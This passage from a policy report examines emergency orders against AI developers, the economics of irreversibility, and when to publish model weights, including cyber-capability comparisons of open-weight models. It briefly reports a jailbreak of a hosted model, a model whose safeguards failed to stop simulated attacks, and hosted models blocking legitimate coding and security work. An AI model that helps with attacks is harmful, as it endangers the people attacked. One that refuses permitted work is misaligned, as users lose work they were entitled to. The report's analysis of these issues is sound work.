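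Some problems continued after 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said stopped the reported jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time, but the classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CEPA, a think tank, argued that the episode showed allied governments the danger of depending on American AI.

The threat of another order may also affect other developers. DW reported that OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. When a developer agrees to an informal request like this, its customers have no order to challenge.

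### What an emergency power needs

Regulators need to know about a risky step before a company takes it. Meta's announcement gave the Cologne court time to rule before training began, while Italy's authority acted four months after ChatGPT's launch. Under a US executive order of June 2026, developers can choose to show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before release. But advance notice helps only if officials use the time well. Anthropic said it had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but officials raised their objection three days after the launch.

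Emergency orders also depend on regulators being able to reach the operator. Italy's authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, but DeepSeek said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its R1 model was also free to download, so blocking its app could not withdraw the model.

A regulator can issue a narrower order if the operator can switch off part of its service. OpenAI could block one country, whereas Anthropic could not separate users by nationality. If a developer can disable a single feature, such as searching code for flaws, a regulator can stop the dangerous use without affecting translators and teachers.

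The standard of proof should depend on how long the order lasts. Suppose suspending a hosted model costs its users $2 million a day and could prevent $500 million of irreparable harm. A three-day suspension costs $6 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of preventing the harm is more than 1.2 per cent. For a 19-day suspension, which costs $38 million, the chance would have to exceed 7.6 per cent. Officials could therefore act on fairly weak evidence at first, provided the order expires quickly and they need stronger evidence to extend it. A requirement that the harm be "likely", as in *Winter*, would demand far stronger evidence for either suspension.

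Mistaken orders need to be corrected quickly. War on the Rocks proposes that Congress create a narrow emergency power with written findings, strict time limits and review by a judge, and that the government bear the burden of proof. The GDPR's three-month limit would be too long for a case like Fable 5. A government laboratory could probably have checked Anthropic's main factual claim, that other models could find the same flaws, in a few days.

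Compensation would reduce the harm from mistakes that take longer to correct. American courts usually require private plaintiffs to put up money before granting a preliminary injunction, to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction proves wrong. The federal government is exempt from that rule, and the directive against Anthropic was not an injunction, so nobody had set money aside for the company or its customers.

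## When irreversibility justifies acting before the evidence is in

An emergency order interrupts something a company has already begun, so to prevent an irreversible step, a regulator has to act earlier, usually before anyone knows how dangerous the step is. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for land, forests and the climate. Their main result is that if one choice is irreversible and better information is coming, an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits undervalues waiting.

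### The value of waiting to learn

Suppose a government can develop a piece of wild land now or decide next year. It can't restore the wilderness once it develops the land, but if it waits, it can still develop the land next year, when it will know more about what the wilderness is worth. Analysts often replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and choose the option with the highest total. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that this method favours development too much, because it ignores the government's ability to act on what it learns. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

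The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose publication would bring benefits of $10 million a year for two years, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the model is dangerous and causes $50 million of harm in the second year. Suppose also that a year of research would show for certain whether the model is dangerous.

| Choice | First year ($ million) | Second year, on average | Total |
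|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −5 | 5 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn, and publish only if safe | 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 7 |
| Wait but learn nothing | 0 | 0, because publishing would lose 5 | 0 |
| Host the model now and withdraw it if dangerous | 10 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 17 |

Waiting is better than either publishing now or never publishing. It gives up $10 million in the first year but avoids a 30 per cent chance of a net loss of $40 million in the second, which is an expected loss of $12 million. A regulator that compared only publishing now with never publishing would let the developer go ahead.

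If the developer would learn nothing by waiting a year, releasing the weights now is better than releasing them later. The developer would face the same risk a year later, with one less year of benefits to weigh against the possible harm.

Hosting does best because the provider collects the first year's benefits and can still withdraw the model. The $17 million figure holds only if the model does no harm in the first year and hosting is as useful as publication. But even if hosting brought only half the benefits, hosting the model for a year and then publishing the weights if they proved safe would still be worth $12 million.

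*Quasi-option value* is the value of keeping a choice open because better information will arrive before it must be made. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses it as the difference between deciding with the information and deciding without it. In the example, let *B* be the second-year benefit of publishing after a wait, which is 10 if the model is safe and −40 if it is dangerous. Writing E for an average, the formula is:

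Quasi-option value = E[max(*B*, 0)] − max(E[*B*], 0) = 7 − 0 = 7

The value can't be negative, because a developer can always ignore new information. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the calculation uses only averages.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows how to use the figure. The developer should publish now only if the ordinary net benefit, here $5 million, exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of publishing later without new information. That second value is zero here, so the developer should wait. Some economists instead define quasi-option value as the gain from waiting over the best immediate choice. Under that definition, given in *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, the value would be only $2 million.

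Irreversibility doesn't always justify waiting. If the chance of danger were 20 per cent, publishing now would be worth $10 million and waiting $8 million. A regulator who compared averages would allow publication whenever the chance was below 40 per cent, while one who also counted the value of learning would allow it only below 25 per cent. Counting the value of learning therefore changes the decision only when the chance is between 25 and 40 per cent. Arrow and Fisher accepted that an irreversible action can be right, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in defending them in *Quasi-Option Value*. Arrow and Fisher treated irreversibility as a reduction in the action's benefits, to be weighed like any other.

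The result is most secure for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to publish a file, and can fail when a government chooses how much of something to allow. There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in practice, even for the environment. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how much the forests benefit other countries. But in a survey of 158 people about a polluted lake in Iowa, the value of a year's learning came to more than three quarters of what they would pay for cleaner water.

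### Learning from tests and learning from use

In the example, the developer can do the research without publishing the model. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, where only development provides the information. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without clearing the forest, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether a site contains oil. The case for some development is stronger when nobody can learn without it.

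Even then, a small first step may be enough. An oil company can drill one exploratory well before it builds a whole field. Fisher and Hanemann argue that how much one should do depends on how quickly the information gained from each further step declines.

Both kinds of learning matter for AI. OpenAI could test modified copies of gpt-oss before releasing it, but it couldn't observe in a laboratory what millions of strangers would do with the model. A hosted release to a limited number of users can provide some of that information, and the provider can still withdraw the model. But it reveals less about what people would do with the weights, because users of a hosted model can't remove its safeguards by retraining it.

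### When the regulation is hard to reverse

A regulation can also impose costs that nobody can recover. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed in a 1994 book that a company should sometimes postpone building a factory even if it expects a profit, because it can't get its money back if prices fall. A regulator that makes companies invest in special equipment faces the same problem.

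Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that irreversible damage is a reason to regulate early, while unrecoverable costs are a reason to wait. Suppose a rule would make developers spend $20 million on secure facilities that they can't resell. There is a 30 per cent chance that thieves are after their models. If they are, the facilities would prevent $40 million of harm in each of two years.

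Imposing the rule now is worth 0.3 × 80 − 20 = $4 million. If the regulator waits a year and learns whether the threat is real, it can impose the rule only if necessary, which is worth 0.3 × (40 − 20) = $6 million, so waiting is better. But if thieves would take the weights in the first year and go on misusing them in the second, a rule imposed after a year would prevent nothing, so the regulator should act now.

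In Pindyck's models, more uncertainty always leads to later regulation. When Pindyck made the future level of a pollutant that never disperses four times as variable, the amount of pollution that justified regulation rose from 6.7 to 16.2 million tons. The reason is that regulation commits society to a long series of costs, whereas a short delay adds only a little pollution. Pindyck acknowledges that it may be extreme to assume that none of a policy's costs can be recovered.

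Publishing weights reverses this comparison. A single day of inaction can be enough for irreversible publication, while another month of restriction mainly means losing a month of benefits. Pindyck's reasoning therefore supports a short restriction on publication more than waiting to regulate. It also counts against a permanent ban, or a rule that requires large investments before anyone knows whether they will help.

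Other economists have found that either effect can be stronger. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, contrasts the risk of lasting environmental damage with the risk of wasting money on pollution controls. Pindyck reports Kolstad's earlier finding that if a policy has no unrecoverable costs, faster learning justifies lower emissions at first, but if it has some, faster learning could justify either lower or higher initial emissions.

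Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, observes that unrecoverable costs and inflexible politics often outweigh irreversible environmental damage. By contrast, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes from earlier climate studies that the damage usually matters more under realistic assumptions. According to this work, waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is best if they learn slowly and a sudden, lasting change could come soon. Neither finding applies directly to AI, where the speed of learning and the costs of regulation are different.

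Regulators can commit themselves to less by making a rule temporary. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. Legislators could similarly make an AI rule expire unless they renew it. This helps because permanent rules can be hard to repeal, especially if companies that have paid to comply want their new competitors to pay too. But letting a rule expire doesn't undo all its effects, since a start-up that closed because of the rule may not reopen.

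Frequent rule changes can also discourage investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* argues that stable and credible policy may encourage investment more than tax incentives do. A developer deciding whether to build a secure data centre needs some confidence that the requirements won't change soon after it is finished.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with regulating new technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

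Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that once secondary schools have adopted AI chatbots, they may be unable to reverse the change, even if it becomes clear that students learn less. The provider of a hosted chatbot could switch it off in an afternoon, but teachers who had rebuilt their courses around it would need longer to return to the old ones. In the example, the power to withdraw a hosted model is worth $12 million, the difference between hosting the model and publishing it now. That value falls as people come to depend on the model.

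When a developer publishes a model's weights, control over the model can disappear in a day instead of over many years. Regulators have very little time to stop publication after learning that it is planned. Laws also tend to change more slowly than technology, which scholars call the pacing problem.

Collingridge, who didn't expect better forecasts to solve the dilemma, advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock similarly argue for extensive efforts to keep governments' options open in case AI transforms society. They address people who already think such AI is possible, and don't try to persuade anyone else. Their argument will carry less weight with a regulator who thinks it very unlikely.

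### The precautionary principle

Many environmental laws and treaties contain a *precautionary principle*, a rule for acting under scientific uncertainty. Under the best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for inaction, but it doesn't specify how much governments should spend on prevention or how likely the damage must be before they act.

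Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require whoever proposes an activity to prove first that it is safe. Sunstein objects that a government applying such a rule consistently could do nothing, because every option, including regulation, carries some risk. In Sunstein's view, the strong principle seems to offer clear guidance only when people overlook some of the risks.

Sunstein proposes a narrower rule, the irreversible harm precautionary principle. Under this rule, regulators should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open when a harm might be irreversible and they expect to learn more about it. The rule is close to Arrow and Fisher's argument, and it also limits how much precaution a regulator can justify. In the example, hosting the model first is worth $10 million more than waiting, the next best choice, so a requirement to host would be reasonable if it cost $3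 million but not if it cost $30 million.

Such a calculation requires probabilities, which regulators may not have. Sunstein accepts that when nobody can estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe, it can make sense to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, provided this doesn't sacrifice too much. This condition matters because critics and supporters of a new technology can both describe a terrible worst case. For example, a regulator who fears a pandemic made with AI might ban a model, while one who fears a natural pandemic might want the same model released to vaccine researchers.

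### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman apply the theory to a technology like AI that can spread through the whole economy. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some industries that use it can't switch back. The harm is proportional to the technology's capabilities, on the assumption that a more powerful tool does more damage when people misuse it.

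Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. An industry should switch once the extra output that year exceeds the expected loss from a disaster:

Extra output > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if the industry can't switch back

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the industry can't switch back. In their illustration *μ* starts at 20 per cent, *λ* is 5 per cent a year and *η* is 50 per cent, which gives a 0.5 per cent chance that a disaster arrives in the first year and the industry can't switch back. After a disaster, the yearly harm in each industry would be one to five times its output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 per cent. With these figures, their formula gives the following results.

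| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is still coming | Industries that should have switched, at 2.6% growth | At 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | None | None |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. More surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should take longer to spread through the whole economy, because a more capable technology would do more harm in a disaster, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little. The result reverses if the harm is small relative to what the technology produces.

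Irreversibility causes all of the delay in this model. If every industry could switch back immediately, *η* would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one.

Private companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each industry could correct this, but to set it, a government would need to know a lot about each industry's risks. A simpler policy is to ban the technology only in the industries where it could do the most harm, and lift the ban once a disaster looks unlikely enough. They compare this with the EU AI Act, which sets stricter rules for high-risk uses.

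Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20 per cent risk by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts. Their numbers are not a forecast, and they warn readers to interpret their conclusions with caution. They also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast no matter how few industries use the technology. If people learn mainly from use, a slow start would also slow the learning. The economist Joshua Gans found in 2025 that learning from real use generally strengthens the case for faster adoption, particularly if adoption can be reversed.

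Later models allow for experiments. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a restricted setting. After a test, the regulator would allow the release or withdraw the algorithm. They find that this works better than a tax on expected harm, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them believes.

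Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning from use with learning over time. In their model, a company can expand a technology but can never shrink it. They recommend that the regulator limit how far the company may expand it in each period, and raise the limit as reassuring evidence arrives. A company with private information about a danger can still expand more slowly than the limit allows.

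They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result for society when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. It is also the only such policy the regulator would still have reason to follow later, which matters because a company may ignore a limit it expects the regulator to abandon. The proof assumes that the company is more willing than society to take risks, so it doesn't cover a company that is too cautious. It also assumes that the regulator can measure and enforce the limit, which is possible for the number of users of a hosted model but not for copies of published weights.

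Koh and Sanguanmoo don't claim that governments should already impose such limits. In hindsight, they judge a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments to have been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and developers had learned a great deal by building them. The learning that a pause would have prevented is a fair objection. But the absence of harm doesn't show on its own that a precaution was unnecessary. In the example with a 30 per cent risk, waiting is the right choice even though the model turns out to be safe 70 per cent of the time.

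### When early action is justified

A regulator who delays a release needs a plan for learning something during the delay. The example assumed perfect research, but real tests miss some dangers. Suppose the research always clears a safe model but sometimes clears a dangerous one too. Each percentage point of dangerous models it misses reduces the value of waiting by $120,000, so waiting beats publishing now only if the research catches more than five dangerous models in six. A regulator who expects no such test would have to justify a restriction by the known risk alone.

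The possible loss also has to be large compared with the benefits of publishing now. If a dangerous model would cause $40 million of harm instead of $50 million, publishing at once would be worth $8 million and waiting still only $7 million. Waiting would be better only if the harm exceeded about $43 million. For smaller or more easily repaired harms, a regulator may do better to rely on liability and let developers decide when to release.

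Finally, the delay has to preserve the choice of whether to release the model. It doesn't if thieves steal the weights from a poorly protected server in the meantime, or if a rival publishes an equally dangerous model. It also doesn't if the developer is a start-up that runs out of money while it waits, because the regulator has then prevented the release for good, even if the research later shows that the model was safe.

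## Deciding whether and when to release model weights

A developer that waits to learn whether its model is dangerous may see a rival publish an equally dangerous one in the meantime. In the earlier example, publishing immediately was worth $5 million on average, and waiting for a year of research was worth $7 million. The model had a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case it would cause $50 million of harm. Now let *s* be the probability that a rival publishes an equivalent model while the developer waits. If the developer's model is dangerous, so is the rival's, and the harm occurs anyway:

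Value of waiting = 7 − *s* × 0.3 × 50 = 7 − 15*s*

Publishing immediately is still worth $5 million, assuming that two dangerous models do no more harm than one. It is therefore better than waiting once *s* exceeds about 0.13, so even a modest chance of a rival can outweigh the quasi-option value of waiting. Hosting the model for the first year is much less sensitive to rivals. It is now worth $(17 − 15*s*) million, which is more than publishing immediately unless *s* is above 0.8.

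This calculation counts the harm from the rival's model but ignores its benefits. Suppose the rival publishes after a year and its model is as useful as the developer's. Waiting is then worth 7 − 12*s*, and publishing immediately is better only if *s* exceeds about 0.17. If the rival would publish today, the developer's own release adds neither benefit nor harm, so waiting is never worse. The argument that someone else will publish anyway therefore supports an early release only if the rival's model would be less useful than the developer's or come out later.

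### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a way to assess open-weight models. In its framework, an analyst names a specific threat and the people behind it, then estimates how serious the threat is without open models and how well existing defences work. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse and considers how easily defenders could respond. Finally, the analyst states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

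Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own two assessments, they judged the marginal risk of fake sexual images to be considerable, because users can train an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone. They judged the risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too.

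The second judgement dates from February 2024 and assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption is harder to justify now. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. However, researchers can still find many of the same bugs without the most advanced models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

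The answer also depends on what the model is compared with. Kimi K3.1 Pro adds a great deal to what an attacker could do with a search engine, but on Moonshot's own test it adds little to what the open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash could already do. Each release in a series can have a small marginal risk even when their combined risk is large. If each of ten models makes attackers 5 per cent more capable than the one before, the total increase is 63 per cent. A regulator could detect this cumulative increase by also comparing every new model with what people could do on one fixed date.

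Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Commey's four release policies

Marginal risk differs between groups of people. An intelligence service might obtain a comparable model whatever the developer does, while a small-time fraudster might not. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) builds an economic model around this difference. It includes *sophisticated adversaries*, such as states and organised criminals; *opportunistic attackers*, who misuse whatever is easy to get; and *defenders*, such as the many separate people who maintain free software. The developer can choose among four policies.

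| Policy | Who gets the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Approved users or customers of a hosted service | Monitor use and withdraw the model |
| Early access for defenders | Selected defenders first, everyone later | The same, until it publishes the weights |
| Open weights with safeguards | Everyone immediately | Deter casual misuse, though skilled users can remove the safeguards |
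| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Everyone immediately | Very little |

If the developer withholds the weights, adversaries and defenders may find a *substitute*, another route to a comparable capability. They might steal the weights, distil a hosted model, develop their own or download a rival's. Commey gives each group an *acquisition rate*, λ, and the group waits an average of 1/λ years for an adequate substitute. The rates of independent routes add up, so an adversary with a rate of 0.5 from theft and 0.5 from foreign releases has a total rate of 1 and waits one year on average, instead of two with either route alone.

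Commey counts the loss from irreversibility separately. Each policy has continuing benefits and harms, and publishing weights also has a one-time loss, which covers harm that persists because nobody can recall the copies. Ordinary misuse stays in the continuing harms, so it isn't counted twice. Controlled access can also have a one-time loss, for example if someone breaks into the provider or a failure cuts off all its customers at once.

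At the discount rate Commey uses, 35 per cent a year, a one-time loss of $100 million is equivalent to losing $35 million every year from now on. Even if a hostile state already had an adequate substitute, publishing the weights would be worthwhile only if the benefit to defenders and other users exceeded the extra cost of misuse by at least $35 million a year.

### Whom withholding delays

After *t* years of withholding, a group has found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Publishing the weights raises that probability to 1, an increase of e^(−λ*t*). The table applies this after one year to the rates in Commey's main illustration, which assumes that opportunistic attackers have almost no way to find a substitute.

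| Group | Acquisition rate | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | What publishing adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Very long | Near 0 | Nearly 100 points |

Withholding weights gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders whenever the adversaries find substitutes faster, that is, when λ(adversaries) > λ(defenders). If *ρ* is the discount rate, a group can expect to have the capability for λ/(*ρ*(λ + *ρ*)) discounted years, which increases with λ. With the rates in the table, the adversaries' advantage is 0.18 discounted years, or about two months.

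That alone doesn't justify publishing, because opportunistic attackers show the largest increase in the table. Adversaries may also benefit more from the same model than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries as it is to defenders. After a year, publishing has still added slightly more to adversaries' abilities than to defenders'.

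In a simplified version of the calculation, publishing can become better than controlled access once adversaries find substitutes fast enough. But their speed may not change which option is better. Controlled access is better at any speed if opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are severe enough, and publishing is better even when adversaries are slow if its benefits are very large.

### Early access for defenders

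A developer can give a model to selected defenders and publish the weights later. Security researchers do something similar when they report a flaw privately and give the software's maker time to fix it before describing it publicly.

Early access gives defenders a real head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Let μ be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ the adversaries' acquisition rate and τ the length of early access in years. Commey gives the probability of success as:

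μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries do, and the second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the weights are public.

| Situation | μ | λ | Early access | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders take about five months on average, adversaries just over a year | 2.5 | 0.95 | One year | 70% |
| Defenders take two years, adversaries three months | 0.5 | 4 | One year | 11% |
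| As in the first row, with a shorter period | 2.5 | 0.95 | Two weeks | 9% |
| Defenders take two weeks, adversaries just over a year | 26 | 0.95 | Two weeks | 62% |

A long period of early access can't make up for slow defenders. In the second row, even unlimited early access would succeed only one time in nine. If defenders are ready to act as soon as they get the model, a short period can work.

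The formula describes one typical deployment. Commey leaves out failed repairs and the possibility that recipients leak the model, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA.

Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that on 14 August 2026 Z.ai offered selected partners early access to GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find software flaws. The company said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after further safety work. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told the reporters that this appeared to be the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

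Anthropic had restricted a similar model for longer. Chmura recounts in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026) that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the programme's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai published a model with similar abilities about five months after Anthropic's announcement.

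The number of flaws found reflects how busy the defenders were, but the Firefox experiment shows that a flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix.

Commey recommends tying early access to milestones, such as how many repairs defenders have tested and how many important systems they have protected. A developer that sets the release date in advance may publish the weights while most hospitals are still waiting for an update.

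### How the preferred policy changes with the assumptions

Commey compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of 13 assumptions, including the acquisition rates, the amount of misuse and the cost of irreversible losses. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, early access for defenders in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent.

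Commey chose the range for each assumption to illustrate the arguments and didn't estimate it from data, so these shares are not probabilities that each policy is right. With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7 per cent of combinations. With wider ranges, its share rose to 32.3 per cent, almost level with open weights with safeguards at 33.4 per cent. Many of the results were also close. Early access was best in 642 combinations in the main comparison, but its margin was negligible in 118 of them.

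The comparison is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. Controlled access came out ahead in 25.3 per cent of the combinations in which adversaries were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9 per cent of those in which they were fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse made a bigger difference, as the share rose from 2.5 per cent of the combinations with the least misuse to 38.2 per cent of those with the most. The assumed benefits of openness also mattered more than the adversaries' speed, yet debates about withholding weights often focus on whether rivals or foreign states will catch up.

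In Commey's main illustration, the best policy was 1.72 years of early access followed by publication, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed.

### How far open-weight models lag

Tests of published models give some idea of how soon substitutes appear. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks and several longer simulated attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers the more recent GLM-5.3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed the hacking and overall ability of the earlier GLM-5.2.

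Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also estimate how far open-weight models lag in general ability. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its estimate is close to the average of about four months that it cites from the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
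|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 tests | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | Several | 4.4 months |
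| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |

AISI later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, which implies a lag of about five months in hacking ability. The lag was therefore still roughly four to seven months in late 2026. The estimates come from different tests, so the variation between them doesn't show that the lag is growing or shrinking.

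These comparisons are all with closed models that developers had announced or released. As Raschka points out, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind their best unreleased work is probably longer.

Whether a model is an adequate substitute also depends on what someone wants to do with it. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. But in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choice, which the strongest closed models did about half the time. An attacker who targets poorly defended small businesses could therefore find K3 an adequate substitute, but one who needs to break into an up-to-date browser would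 not.

The lag depends on how quickly both adversaries and defenders acquire a model. A published model raises both rates because it reaches both groups on the same day. Suppose open-weight models give each group a rate of 2 a year, and theft gives adversaries another 0.5. Adversaries then wait 4.8 months on average and defenders 6 months. Without the open models, adversaries would wait two years on average and defenders would have no substitute. Open-weight rivals can therefore shrink the advantage that withholding a model gives to thieves, although defenders without suitable hardware may be unable to use the models they download.

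### How long developers have delayed release

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and released progressively larger versions, partly to watch for misuse. It published the largest version 264 days after the announcement. Later delays have been much shorter. Commey notes that Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all came out on the day their developers announced them. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, and Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3's weights about two weeks after its announcement.

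The delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights is an imperfect measure of caution. OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights on the day it announced the model, but it had already postponed the model for safety tests. Moonshot waited 11 days to release K3's weights, but it let the public use K3 on its servers from the first day, so defenders got no exclusive head start. The wait did give governments time to test the model. UK AISI / CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights came out, and reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Moonshot still released the weights on schedule (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

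If the developer of the strongest model now waited 264 days to publish its weights, as long as GPT-2's delay, a rival would probably release a comparable open-weight model first, since that usually takes less time. The last few months of the delay would then protect people much less than the first few, because attackers could already download the rival's model.

### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six things that a sound release decision requires and that nobody has yet measured well:

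- how long sophisticated adversaries take to obtain an adequate substitute by any route
- how long different kinds of defenders take to obtain one they can legally use, and what it costs them
- how long defenders need to turn access to a model into working protection
- how many people would misuse a model only because it was easy to download, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra protection comes from letting many people take part, and whether it is cheaper to turn a model's abilities into attacks than into defences
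- how often the safeguards on hosted models block legitimate security work, how long an exemption takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems

There are isolated observations on some of these. For example, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse a real attack, but one incident doesn't show how often such refusals happen. Project Glasswing's members counted the flaws they found, but counting how many users installed the repairs, and how quickly, would better show whether early access worked.

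Developers could collect much of this information themselves, but they have reasons to favour particular answers. A company that sells access to a hosted model earns more by withholding the weights, even when withholding them protects nobody. A company that wants its model to become an industry standard may publish the weights too readily, because other people suffer most of the harm from misuse. Commey therefore considers a developer's preference a poor guide to what is best for society.

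Commey suggests that a developer write down which groups its decision would affect, how likely each is to find a substitute, and what evidence supports those estimates. The developer should also state in advance what would make it reconsider, such as a foreign release of comparable weights, a large fall in the cost of running the model, or defenders' failure to install promised repairs. A developer that has withheld its weights can respond to such news by publishing them or extending early access, but one that has published them can only help defenders and change what it releases next.

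## Legal checks before data is collected or a model is released

Developers usually decide for themselves when to release a model, and companies largely decide how much personal data to keep. A law can make them justify these decisions beforehand. Some laws require only a written risk assessment, while others require an official's approval.

### Collecting less data and deleting it sooner

A thief can't steal data that a company never collected or has already deleted. Article 5 of the GDPR therefore limits both collection and storage. Its *data minimisation* rule allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a specific purpose. Its *storage limitation* rule requires the company to delete the data or make it anonymous once it no longer needs to know whom the data describes. Archives and researchers can keep data for longer if they protect it properly.

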